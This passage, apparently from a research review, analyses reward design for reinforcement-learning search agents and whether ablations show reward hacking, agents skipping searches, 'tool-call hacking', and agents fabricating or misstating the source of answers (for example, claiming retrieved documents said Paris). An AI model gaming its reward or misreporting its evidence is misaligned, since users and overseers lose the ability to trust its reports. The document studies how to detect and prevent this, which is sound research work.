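The repeated Aᵀ looks like a misprint for Aˢ × Aᵀ, and the difference matters for answers from memory. For example, a correct, well-reasoned answer with insufficient evidence might have Aˢ = −0.5, Aᵀ = 1 and Aᴬ = 0.8. The product of the three is −0.4, so the rule applies. As printed, Aᴾ is −0.08, and subtracting it raises the advantage of the unsupported answer. With Aˢ in place of one Aᵀ, Aᴾ is +0.04, and subtracting it lowers the advantage. Both effects are small.

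A separate filter removes questions on which the rollouts are all completely right or all completely wrong. He and colleagues added it because they had seen training collapse when many groups were of this kind. However, the filter limits the sufficiency reward, because it discards questions on which every answer is wrong but a reward for finding evidence could still distinguish good searches from bad ones.

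### The ablation

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained on the same 8,148 questions, with five rollouts per question and five passages per search. They tested on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and on all 125 Bamboogle questions. The full method, starting from the instruction-tuned model, had exact-match scores of 41.0% on HotpotQA, 52.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 19.4% on MuSiQue and 44.0% on Bamboogle. The corresponding F1 scores were 54.2, 59.6, 30.0 and 54.7.

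He and colleagues then retrained the agent with one of the three added rewards missing. The table gives averages over the four test sets, along with three comparisons. Plain GRPO uses none of the added rewards. "Search-R1, retrained" is a version they trained on their own data, with F1 as the only reward. The last row shows the original model answering from memory.

| Model | Exact match | F1 | Searches per question |
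|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.3 | 49.6 | 2.35 |
| Without thinking reward | 34.3 | 43.4 | not reported |
| Without reflection reward | 31.5 | 41.7 | not reported |
| Without sufficiency reward | 31.4 | 40.1 | not reported |
| Plain GRPO | 33.8 | 44.2 | 2.93 |
| Search-R1, retrained | 35.4 | 43.8 | 2.40 |
| No training, no search | 15.4 | 21.7 | 0 |

*Exact match and F1 in percent. Each test set has equal weight in the averages.*

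Removing the sufficiency reward lowered exact match by 7.9 percentage points and F1 by 9.5. He and colleagues write that the model "may engage in reward hacking". They suspect that without the sufficiency term, the agent learns to earn its reward without properly consulting documents.

The drop is too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. A score of around 40% has a standard error of about 2 points on a set of 500 questions, and more than 4 points on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions but makes up a quarter of the average. The standard error is about 1.4 points for the average over all four sets, and roughly 2 points for the difference between two models' averages.

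The same calculation says nothing about variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings can end up with different accuracy, and He and colleagues give a single figure for each setting. Some of their other comparisons show how sensitive the results are to changes that have no obvious connection to skipping documents:

- Keeping all the rewards but replacing GRPO with Reinforce++ lowered average exact match from 39.3% to 34.7%.
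- Retrieving more than the default five passages per search cost as much as 3.6 points.
- Reducing the three added rewards steadily over the whole run, instead of near the end, cost 2.35 points.

None of these drops is as large as 7.9 points, but the first is more than half of it.

### Does the drop point to reward hacking?

The suspicion is worth taking seriously, because the 3-billion-parameter model did better without search at the start of training. When He and colleagues tested it before training with a prompt that made search optional, it reached an average F1 of 10.6%, compared with 21.7% when it answered directly. It did worse with search on all four test sets. By the reasoning of the previous section, an answer reward alone would at first favour direct answers by about 11 points. A sufficiency reward with a weight of 0.3 would offset this if at least 37% of searching rollouts found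 enough evidence.

Removing a term also isn't a safe simplification in general. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward with terms left out is usually still hackable, even though it might seem harder to exploit.

But the incentive at the start of training can't be the full explanation, because plain GRPO and the retrained Search-R1 faced it too, and both learned to search without a sufficiency reward. Plain GRPO ended up searching 2.93 times per question and Search-R1 2.40 times, compared with 2.35 for the full method. On MuSiQue, plain GRPO searched 3.9 times per question and the full method 2.6.

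These two models raise another problem for the reward-hacking explanation. Plain GRPO, which has no added rewards, scored 4.1 points higher on F1 and 2.4 points higher on exact match than the model that lost only its sufficiency reward. If accuracy falls because nothing rewards sufficient evidence, plain GRPO should do at least as badly. The exact-match gap could be chance, but there is no sign that plain GRPO did worse.

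Plain GRPO isn't a perfect control. It also lacked the filter for questions on which all rollouts were right or all were wrong, and its answer reward collapsed during training before partly recovering. With the filter, it might well have scored higher, and the comparison would then support the explanation even less. The high search count may be related to the collapse, but the retrained Search-R1 had a similar F1 score with fewer searches.

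The run without the reflection reward had an exact match of 31.5%, practically the same as the 31.4% without the sufficiency reward. A gap of 0.1 points in the average corresponds to half a question on Bamboogle. The F1 gap of 1.6 points is also within the sampling error. The reflection reward concerns changes between a first and a second answer and doesn't depend on whether the agent read anything. If removing it can lower accuracy this much, skipped documents aren't needed to explain a drop of this size.

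The agent also probably didn't stop searching altogether, since it still scored 31.4% on exact match, twice what the untrained model scored from memory. Training can improve answers from memory, but probably not by enough to explain that score. The same model averaged only 13.6% when He and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer without documents. Even a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, averaged only about 22% on the same four collections when Jin and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning without a search engine.

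The agent could have stopped searching on some questions. If it had skipped the search on a random third of the questions and answered those no better than the untrained model, average exact match would have fallen by about 8 points, which is the drop He and colleagues observed. But an agent that skips searches to gain reward would tend to skip them where its memory is good enough, so accuracy should fall much less.

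This suggests a deeper problem with inferring reward hacking from a fall in accuracy. Hacking raises the proxy at the expense of the true objective, but in this ablation the largest part of the proxy was the answer's F1 score, which fell. An agent that had found a way to earn the answer reward without documents should have had a good F1 score and poor evidence, so its hacking might not show up in accuracy at all.

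The hacking explanation could still hold if the agent kept its reward high on the training questions with habits that failed on the test questions. In the run without the thinking reward, the answer reward during training stayed close to that of the full method, although F1 on the test sets was 6.2 points lower. So in this setup, test accuracy can drop without a similar drop in training reward. If the same happened without the sufficiency reward, hacking could explain it, but so could ordinary overfitting.

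The agent might also have learned to exploit the remaining rewards, either by writing reasoning designed to score well with the thinking judge or by giving a wrong first answer in order to correct it. Both would be reward hacking, but unrelated to neglecting documents.

#### Changes that may have come with the ablation

He and colleagues do not say what happened to the difficulty weight and the consistency penalty when they removed the sufficiency reward. If they switched the judge off and set every sufficiency score to zero, the difficulty weight would be 1.50 for every question. Questions on which all five rollouts find the evidence would then count three times as much as in the full method, so training would put more emphasis on easy questions. The consistency penalty would disappear, because a product that includes zero is never negative. The ablation would therefore have changed the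 difficulty weight and removed the consistency penalty as well as the sufficiency reward.

If they instead kept the judge running for these two steps, the sufficiency score still influenced training after it was removed from the reward. The comparison is then cleaner, but it measures the effect of only one of the three uses.

In either case, GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards also changes the influence of the remaining terms.

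A simpler explanation for the drop may be that the agent learns to search well from the sufficiency reward. When two rollouts give the same wrong answer but only one found the right documents, that one gets a higher sufficiency reward. Without this reward, the agent has to learn from the answer and from the thinking grade, which can be high for careful reasoning about incomplete evidence. It would then search as often as before but find less. This would fit the preliminary study, where the agent's main problems were bad matches and early stopping. But it doesn't explain why plain GRPO did better, and no measurement in the study tests it directly.

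In one case study, bad searching could easily be mistaken for a refusal to search. He et al. present the question about John de Ferrers' father as a case in which the plain GRPO model guesses too early, without sufficient evidence, although the model had searched twice. It first searched for who the father was, picked up an unrelated Roger Ferrers from the results, and then searched for that man's burial place.

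### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Most of the missing evidence could come from rerunning the retrained model on the test questions. The first thing to measure would be the number of searches, which He and colleagues had already counted for three other models. The share of rollouts without any search would be more informative than the average number of searches, since an agent might skip searching on easy questions and search more on hard ones.

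Another useful test is to disable search and see how far accuracy falls. If the agent was answering from memory, the drop should be small. A third test is to have the judge assess the retrieved documents alone, without the agent's reasoning. The combination of results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

| What the agent learned without the sufficiency reward | Searches | Accuracy with search disabled | Retrieved documents |
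|---|---|---|---|
| To skip the search | Far fewer | Nearly the same | Mostly absent |
| To search but answer from memory | About the same | Nearly the same | Often sufficient |
| To stop too early | Somewhat fewer | Much lower | Often incomplete |
| To search with poor queries | About the same or more | Much lower | Often irrelevant |
| To reason badly from good evidence | About the same | Much lower | Often sufficient |

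*Predictions relative to the full method for searches, and relative to the same agent with search enabled for accuracy.*

An agent could behave differently on different questions, so the results would have to be broken down by question. Deleting the evidence would test more directly whether the agent relied on it.

Training records would help show whether the agent hacked its reward. If the answer reward stayed high while the share of rollouts with sufficient documents fell, that would be good evidence of reward hacking. If the answer reward also fell, the agent had learned less. But if the thinking or reflection rewards rose as the answer reward fell, that would suggest the agent was exploiting the remaining reward terms. The judge could record sufficiency throughout training without its score affecting the updates.

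A clean repeat of the ablation would remove only the sufficiency term from the reward, leaving the difficulty weight and the consistency penalty unchanged. Several training runs with and without the term would then show how much of the 9.5-point fall in F1 comes from removing it.

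## Training runs in which the agent stopped searching

The TIRESRAG-R1 ablation did not record how often the agent searched, but some later studies did. In the clearest case, from *MultiAgent-OPD* (October 2026), a system that had searched on nearly every question stopped searching completely within 100 training steps. Researchers at Alibaba and Zhejiang University had trained it as a comparison for their own method.

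### Reports written without a search

The system divides a search agent's work among three roles. A Leader breaks the question into subtasks, Searchers look these up and write short reports, and an Answerer gives the final answer using the reports the Leader selects. One 4-billion-parameter model plays all three roles under different prompts, so training one role also changes the other two. A workflow is one complete attempt by the whole team.

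In the full method, the Searchers learn from a Teacher rather than from a reward for the final answer. The Teacher is a frozen copy of the model that had already learned to search and write reports in a simpler setup. A token gets a positive advantage if the Teacher assigns it a higher probability than the Searcher did. The variant that stopped searching had an answer reward instead of this feedback.

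| Role | Full method | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Teacher's score for each token | Exact match of the team's answer |
| Leader | Exact match (weight 0.9) and search activity (weight 0.1) | Same |
| Answerer | Exact match of its own answers | Same |

The variant therefore kept a bonus for search activity, but gave it only to the Leader, which can't send queries itself. The bonus grew with the number of steps in which at least one Searcher searched, up to six steps, and each of those steps added less than 0.02.

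The researchers tested the variant every 100 steps on the same 1,000 questions.

| Training step | No search | Answer produced | Exact match | Exact match, finished workflows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 27.0 | 41.7 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 30.9 | 39.2 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 26.0 | 52.1 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

*Percent. The last column divides exact match by the share of workflows that produced an answer.*

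Between steps 300 and 400, the share of workflows with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, and exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. Over the same period, the share that produced an answer rose from 49.9% to 99.3%.

In the final test, none of the 20,000 workflows contained a recorded search, but 99.5% contained subtasks and reports. The Searchers were writing reports without having read anything. The Answerer's prompt allows it to use its own knowledge as well as the reports, so it could answer from memory without breaking its instructions.

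The variant averaged 17.8% exact match over seven test sets, compared with 28.6% for the same team before training. It beat the untrained team only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 27.6% to 22.6%, perhaps because that set's comparison questions are easy to guess.

Accuracy alone would not have shown when the agent stopped searching. Exact match fell by 4.9 points between steps 200 and 300, when almost every workflow still included a search, and by 4.2 points over the next 100 steps, when searching disappeared.

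### Why skipping the search may have paid

The agent probably stopped searching because workflows that searched often failed to finish. At step 300, nearly all workflows searched, and half of them produced no answer and so received an answer reward of zero. At step 400, none searched and nearly all finished. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers did not compare the rewards of searching and non-searching workflows during training.

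The searching team at step 300 was still more accurate (26.0%) than the non-searching team at step 400 (21.8%), so these scores alone don't show whether searching had become the worse strategy by step 400. But the share of workflows that finished had dropped by 29 points between steps 200 and 300, and it may have kept dropping. If finished workflows had stayed 52.1% accurate, searching would have become the worse strategy once fewer than about 42% of workflows finished (21.8 / 52.1).

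The training setup also made finishing more valuable than in the test. During training, the Answerer gave five candidate answers, and the team's outcome counted as correct if any of them matched. Five guesses from memory are more likely to include the right answer than one. The extra guesses also help a workflow that searches, but only if it reaches the Answerer.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for their 0.8-billion-parameter agents, in which the token cap may have acted as a hidden penalty on length. In each of their nine runs, the share of rollouts that hit the cap correlated at 0.98 or higher with the share that had no valid answer. These agents shortened their rollouts early in training but never stopped searching, so a penalty of this kind doesn't always make agents stop searching completely.

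Other runs in *MultiAgent-OPD* suggest that the Searchers' reward mattered:

- The Teacher had learned mainly from an answer reward, but its Searcher also received a small bonus for searching before it wrote a report. It averaged 2.86 searches per question in its simpler workflow, which has no Leader.
- Another version of the three-role team rewarded Searchers for the answer, for a judge's opinion of their reports and for searching. It averaged 4.45 searches.
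- A third version gave the Searchers no training of their own, although they still changed through the shared weights. It reached 29.8% exact match, 12 points more than the variant that stopped searching.

The third comparison is the most informative because the two versions differ mainly in whether the Searchers learned from the final answer. The version in which they did performed much worse.

The researchers conclude that final-answer rewards did not sustain retrieval in this configuration, but caution that the result "does not isolate the contribution of each training choice". The shared weights, the five candidates and the step limit could all have contributed. The researchers also did not measure how much results vary between training runs, so it is unclear how often an agent trained with the same setup would stop searching.

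The count has a small weakness because the recorder detected only non-empty queries between complete search markers and would have missed any query with a broken marker. Nearly all the workflows produced usable reports and answers, so widespread formatting errors are unlikely but possible.

Once searching had disappeared, every workflow gave the Leader a search bonus of zero, so the bonus could do nothing to restore it.

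### Earning reward when the documents are missing

A model can also earn an answer reward on questions where searching could not have found the intended evidence. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which many search-agent studies use, against the supporting documents that annotators had marked for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The copy was missing 295,331 of those documents, and it lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions they had sampled for training.

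These questions affect training only when some rollouts succeed and others fail, because a group with equal rewards provides no learning signal. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with exact match as its only reward answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. All eight rollouts were correct on 831 of those, which leaves 866 questions, almost 10% of the training set, with mixed results. On these, GRPO reinforced whatever the successful rollouts had done, which in many cases was probably to guess or recall the answer. The prompt included an instruction to rely strictly on retrieved information, but the reward didn't depend on whether the model followed it.

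Some of these answers may still have had support, because a passage outside the annotated set can state the same fact. Zhao and colleagues did not check each correct answer for this, so 866 should be treated as an upper estimate of the number of questions on which the agent earned a reward for answering without evidence.

They then added the missing documents and retrained the model with four methods. Search-R1 rewards only the answer. The other three also credit individual steps: GiGPO compares steps taken from similar situations, Tree-GRPO compares branches that begin with the same steps, and IGPO rewards searches that raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

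| Method | Exact match, original corpus | Exact match, repaired corpus | Searches, original corpus | Searches, repaired corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 2.23 | 1.72 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 1.67 | 2.99 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 1.79 | 2.07 |

*The columns give the corpus used in training. All tests used the repaired corpus. Exact match in percent, averaged over five test sets; searches per question.*

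Training on the repaired corpus raised exact match by 2 to 6 points. By comparison, the four methods differed by at most 1.6 points after training on the original corpus.

To find out whether the missing-document questions caused the difference, Zhao and colleagues removed them from training and reran all four methods with each corpus. The gap between the corpora shrank to between 0.2 and 1.0 points. Despite training on a third fewer questions, every method scored at least 1.4 points higher than it had after training on all 9,000 questions with the original corpus, so the missing-document questions had been harming training.

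The search counts make it harder to attribute the harm to agents learning to skip searches. Three methods searched more after training on the repaired corpus, as expected if they had learned to skip searches on the unrepaired one. But Search-R1, which rewards only the answer, searched less. Perhaps training on the unrepaired corpus had taught it to repeat searches that didn't return the evidence. Missing documents can also do harm without rewarding a guess, because training may penalize well-chosen queries that find nothing useful.

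### One search and no more

Zhao and colleagues trained answer-only agents in five combinations of model and query format, and all of them kept searching, averaging between 1.72 and 2.13 searches per question. An agent with such an average could still skip search on some questions. Wang and colleagues classed 23.4% of their 3-billion-parameter agent's rollouts as deficient, but that figure includes rollouts with repeated or invalid queries, so the share without any search was lower.

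In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the run with the fewest searches used IGPO, which has a step-level reward. The 7-billion-parameter base model trained this way ended up making 1.00 searches per question, with an average exact match of only 29.7%. The same model trained with Search-R1 made 1.99 searches per question and reached 45.5%.

The losses came mainly on questions that need several documents. On MuSiQue, the IGPO agent scored 6.9% and the Search-R1 agent 25.2%. On PopQA, which has single-hop questions, the IGPO agent did slightly better, with 43.3% against 41.3%. The IGPO agent seems to use its first search reasonably well and then stop too early. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the base model's probability estimates were too noisy to show which searches had helped.

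An agent can also make one lookup and ignore the result. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. The model could list an entity's relations or follow one to other entities. One of their rewards gave credit for a correct answer, valid calls, useful relations and reasoning that matched the calls.

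The resulting agent was effectively answering from memory, although it made a steady 1.00 calls per question. It answered 32.5% of questions correctly. Every call only listed an entity's relations, a command that never returns an empty result. Only one of 3,531 test questions had a correct answer containing an entity that the tool had returned. When Sun and Kazakov sampled 16 answers to each of 500 questions with and without the tool, access to it made no measurable difference to how often at least one answer was right.

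Another reward gave credit when a returned entity appeared in the answer. With this reward, calls fell from 3.0 to 1.0 per question between steps 250 and 300, and exact match fell from 39.5% to zero. Sun and Kazakov saw this pattern in four separate training runs, so it is better established than the loss of searching in *MultiAgent-OPD*.

A model can use a tool less without becoming less accurate. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a model that answers spatial questions about images could use a tool to locate objects. Its tool use fell from around 20% early in training to about 2% by step 80, while its accuracy on a validation set rose to 59.2%. The model already had the image, so answering directly didn't deprive it of evidence the way skipping a document search can.

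Released models also sometimes answer research questions without looking anything up. DeepSeek-V4 made no tool calls on 31.3% of the 1,969 biomedical questions in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an independent benchmark. Because the benchmark tested only the finished model, it does not show which part of training caused this behaviour.

### Telling a learned preference from a general collapse

GRPO training can also break down in a way unrelated to a preference for memory. Wu and colleagues found that search agents first produced mixtures of letters and stray symbols, then repeated the same word or symbol over and over. They defined the collapse point as the step after which the average reward stays below 80% of its peak for five steps in a row. With Search-R1 training, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at step 40.

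Wu and colleagues trace this to an excess of negative advantages. A negative advantage doesn't specify what should replace the text it penalizes. Since wrong answers often come in perfectly good sentences, training can push the model away from ordinary language along with the errors. In their runs, the negative advantages outweighed the positive ones almost throughout. (Advantages within a group sum to zero, but longer rollouts contribute more tokens, so the totals over tokens can be unequal.)

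They tested this explanation by scaling up the positive advantages at the final-answer step until they had the same weight as the negative ones. The share of outputs with a perplexity above 50, meaning that the model assigned its own text a very low probability, fell from 6.7% to zero. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the collapse. The rebalancing result is fairly strong evidence that the imbalance contributes to the collapse, although the full training recipe included two other changes.

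A broken model may also make no searches. When Sun and Kazakov trained an agent with only an answer reward and one of Search-R1's settings, it made 0.00 search calls per question. None of its 3,531 test outputs had a valid format, and its exact match was zero. Someone who counted the calls without reading the outputs could mistake this model for one that answers from memory.

The variant in *MultiAgent-OPD* seems to have learned to answer without searching, rather than to have lost its general ability to use language. It still wrote reports, 99% of its workflows produced a final answer, and some of those answers were correct. But the reward curve might not have shown this difference. By step 400, exact match on the development questions had fallen to 71% of its peak, and by step 500 to 62%. If the training reward fell similarly, the run would count as a collapse under Wu and colleagues' definition.

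Instability could still have led the agents to stop searching. At step 300, nearly every workflow still searched, but only half produced an answer. Wu and colleagues found that garbled text appeared mostly in the last search round of a rollout. If the agents' language had begun to degrade in the same way, long workflows with several searches would have failed most often, and those that skipped the search would have earned more reward by comparison. Examining the unfinished workflows from around step 300 would help test this. Garbled text would suggest that instability created the incentive to skip searching. Readable text in workflows that ran out of steps would suggest inefficient searching instead.

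## Rewards for extracting and citing evidence

Rewarding an agent for searching can keep it from skipping the search, but it may then search only to get the reward. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that answered questions about images and received an extra reward for using tools. It used tools more, but some calls were redundant, and it often wrote its answer before calling a tool.

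Other designs reward the evidence an agent presents, such as a summary, an extract or a list of citations. This helps only if an agent that answers from memory can't present evidence that scores just as well.

### Summaries and extracts

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Search and Refine During Think*, introduced AutoRefine, in which the agent writes a short summary of the documents after every search. The reward is

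$$R = \begin{cases} F_1 & \text{if } F_1 > 0\\ 0.1 & \text{if } F_1 = 0 \text{ and the summaries contain the reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

AutoRefine gives a correct answer a reward of 1 whether it comes from memory or from documents. The agent's summaries affect the reward only when its final answer shares no words with the reference, so AutoRefine adds no reason to search on questions the agent can already answer. It can help on questions the agent can't answer yet, because under GRPO a summary reward of 0.1 has as much effect as a larger one when every answer in the group is wrong.

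One published example asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The founder of the field is Wilhelm Wundt, so the reference answer is his father, Maximilian Wundt. Two baseline agents searched once and answered "Wilhelm Wundt", which has an F1 of 0.5. The AutoRefine agent noted Wundt's name in its summary, searched for his father and answered correctly. But the first search had also returned Wundt's full name, Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt. An agent that copied it into its summary would have passed the check without finding anything about the father.

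With a 3-billion-parameter base model, the full method averaged 40.5% exact match over seven test sets, compared with 37.6% without the summary reward and 31.2% without the reward or the summaries. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 39.6%, 36.0% and 33.3%. So for the base model, writing summaries helped more than rewarding them did. Shi and colleagues also found that the agent searched more often with the summary reward than without it. Since correct answers from memory already earned full reward, the extra searching probably came from questions the agent was getting wrong.

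AutoRefine's advantage over other methods may be smaller than it first appeared. Shi and colleagues reported that, with the base model, it scored 9.3 points higher than the published figures for Search-R1. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods, using a newer version of Search-R1, and found a lead of 1.4 points.

A month after AutoRefine, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *R-Search*, tried a stricter test of the evidence. Before answering, the agent copies the relevant information from its search results into an evidence section. A frozen model from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then tries to answer the question from this section. The reward is

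$$R = F_1(\text{agent's answer}) + F_1(\text{second model's answer}) + R_{\text{format}}$$

The format reward is 0.2 for a properly marked answer and another 0.2 for properly marked evidence. An agent that doesn't search also receives the second 0.2, because the prompt tells it to leave the evidence out. A correct direct answer earns 1.4, while a correct answer with good evidence earns 2.4. The 1-point difference is a much stronger incentive to search than He and colleagues' sufficiency reward, which has a weight of 0.3.

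The formula does not check where the evidence came from. An agent could search once, ignore the results and write remembered facts in the evidence section. If those facts led the second model to the right answer, the agent would earn the full 2.4. In one published example, the question is which of two films has the younger director. The evidence section gives both birth years, then adds the agent's own conclusion that Cheryl Dunye is younger than Eric Rohmer. The agent is prompted to preserve the original wording, but the second model can still use the added line.

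The second model can also answer correctly without good evidence, by recalling the answer or guessing between two options. Zhao and colleagues trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has many comparison questions with two options.

Their ablation removed the evidence section and both of its rewards together, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding evidence from that of writing it down. Without them, average F1 over seven test sets fell from 52.4% to 49.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.6% to 57.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one, though the larger model's exact match on Bamboogle was slightly higher. The number of searches rose during training with the full method.

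### Citations that software can check

AutoRefine and R-Search both score text that the agent wrote. Later designs tie the evidence to particular documents, so software can at least confirm that the agent retrieved them. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed one of the most elaborate of these designs in *Proof-of-Use* and later revised it.

They wanted to prevent what they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through well-formed tool calls and correct answers, but its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They describe two signs of it. The agent may fall into a narrow pattern of calls, such as using one tool for everything, or its reasoning or answers may stay the same when someone meaningfully changes the retrieved content. The second sign follows directly from the definition. The first is weaker evidence, because an agent can rely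 on a single tool and still use everything it returns.

The agent in Proof-of-Use has four retrieval tools: web search, a browser that extracts content from web pages, a search of local document collections, and a knowledge graph.

1. Each tool returns a list of numbered pieces of evidence, and each piece has its own identifier.
2. Before reasoning about the results, the agent must state whether they were helpful, yes or no. If yes, it must cite the identifiers of the evidence it found useful. If no, it must cite nothing.
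3. The citation reward for that step is +1 if the format is valid, the verdict matches the citations and the cited identifiers exist. Otherwise it is −1. The rollout's citation reward is the average over these steps, or 0 if the agent called no tool.
4. The perturbation reward tests the verdict. The training program picks one step with valid citations and changes the evidence. If the verdict was yes, it replaces the cited passages with unrelated text. If the verdict was no, it replaces one document with a generated snippet that looks relevant but need not be true.
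5. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives the final answer a support score between 0 and 1, based on how well the cited evidence supports it. The score is 0 if the agent called no tool or had no valid citation step. The judge separately compares the answer with the reference to score its correctness.

If q is the probability of a "yes" verdict before the change and q′ the probability after it, the perturbation reward is

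$$R_{\text{pert}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the verdict was yes}\\ q' - q & \text{if the verdict was no}\end{cases}$$

An agent that was 90% likely to call some passages helpful, and only 20% likely once they are unrelated, earns 0.7.

The support score S and the correctness score C share a weight α, which changes during training:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha S + (1-\alpha)\,C, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-\kappa(\tau-\bar{c})]}$$

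Here c̄ is a running average of correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. While the agent is mostly wrong, α is high and support counts more. As correctness rises past the threshold, correctness takes over. The total reward is

$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pert}} + R_{\text{answer}}}{3}$$

for a correctly formatted rollout and −1 for any other.

The following table shows what different rollouts would earn. It assumes a perturbation reward of 0.7 whenever the agent searched, and a support score of 0 when it cited nothing.

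| Rollout | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, no search | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Correct from memory, after a search marked unhelpful | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Correct from memory, citing a passage that supports it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct, worked out from the cited passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, but supported by the cited passage | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Proof-of-Use gives the agent a strong incentive to search, because an agent that skips the search loses most of its reward. It does much less to ensure that the answer depends on what the search finds. An agent can search once, mark the results unhelpful, answer from memory and still receive nearly the full reward. If it happens to find a passage that supports what it already remembered, it receives the same reward as an agent that needed the passage.

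The perturbation reward doesn't show whether the answer depends on the cited evidence, because it measures a change in the verdict, not in the answer. An agent could learn to recognize relevant passages, cite them correctly and still answer from memory. Designs that compare the agent's answers with and without the evidence test this dependence more directly.

The shift towards correctness is also limited because it happens only within the answer term, while citations and perturbations keep two-thirds of the weight throughout training. Even late in training, a wrong answer with supporting citations can receive twice the reward of a correct answer given without a search. The perturbation for "no" verdicts is also risky because it rewards the agent for becoming more likely to accept a plausible snippet that may be false.

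#### Tests of Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, first on demonstrations by GPT-5 and then with GRPO. They kept only demonstrations with at least three reasoning steps, so the agent had learned to search before reinforcement learning began. They mainly compared it with DeepResearcher+, which they trained with the same tools but only format and answer rewards.

Proof-of-Use averaged 57.2% F1 over seven test sets, compared with 52.6% for DeepResearcher+. Its version trained only on demonstrations reached 35.5%, so much of the result comes from reinforcement learning. But the demonstrations may have contributed to the lead over DeepResearcher+ by giving Proof-of-Use a better starting point.

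The agents also differed in which tools they used. DeepResearcher+ made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser, and its range of tools narrowed during training. Proof-of-Use kept a more even mix. Ma and colleagues regard DeepResearcher+'s reliance on web search as severe tool-call hacking, but the agent may have had little need for the browser. Web search returns a snippet of each page, which may be enough to answer a short factual question.

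Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt Proof-of-Use less than the original DeepResearcher, which has two tools. On the biomedical question set BioASQ, Proof-of-Use's score fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

The most direct test replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". In the published example, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step, a clear case of reasoning that doesn't depend on the documents. Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and chose to try another tool. Ma and colleagues say that the same difference appeared across queries, but they give no rates and don't report how the final answers changed. Proof-of-Use had also been trained on a similar task, since its perturbation reward depends on detecting corrupted evidence.

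They present the reward ablations as training curves, without final scores:

- Testing two steps per rollout instead of one made training more stable and raised final performance.
- Giving support and correctness fixed equal weights slowed early learning and lowered the level the agent eventually reached.
- Removing the support score made training unstable, with frequent collapses in its later stages.

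The collapses are as ambiguous as the drop in He and colleagues' ablation, because Ma and colleagues give no search counts for these runs.

### Labelling the source of an answer

SOAR makes the agent's memory visible as a separate source. Every query goes to a retriever, which returns three Wikipedia passages, and also to the agent model itself. The model sees only the query and lists what it knows about it. Both sets of results go into the rollout, labelled external and internal. Before answering, the agent must declare which of the two its answer comes from. The reward is

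$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{match}}$$

where the match term is 1 if software finds the answer in the declared source.

The formula for this reward penalizes improper reliance on internal knowledge less than Huang and colleagues' description suggests. A correct answer from memory earns the full 1.3 if the recalled facts contain it and the agent labels it internal, the same as a correct answer from the documents. A direct answer without any search can earn at most 1.2, because there are no results to match. The agent loses reward for naming a source that doesn't contain its answer. The match term therefore rewards accurate labels, but an agent that remembers an answer can still label it external if the answer appears in the documents.

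Accurate labels would have helped in one of their examples, a question about where the Louisiana Purchase was signed. A Search-R1 agent retrieved three documents about the treaty, none of which mentioned Paris. It then wrote that it knew from the search results that the treaty was signed in Paris. The answer was correct and earned full reward, although the agent had misstated its source.

Another question is which of two films came out first. The search returned a date for only one, 1992. The Search-R1 agent made up a date of 1978 for the other and answered wrongly. The SOAR agent also recalled 1978, but because this appeared as an internal result, it searched again and found the correct date, 2002.

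To measure such cases, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether each rollout's reasoning or answer depended on the information supplied to the agent. They use the term "evidence fabrication" for rollouts that fail this test. In a manual check, the judge was right in 197 of 200 cases.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 16.08 | 7.57 | 24.14 |
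| SOAR without the match reward | 6.75 | 2.75 | 10.79 |
| SOAR | 4.05 | 1.34 | 6.92 |

*Percent of rollouts with fabricated evidence, for a 3-billion-parameter model.*

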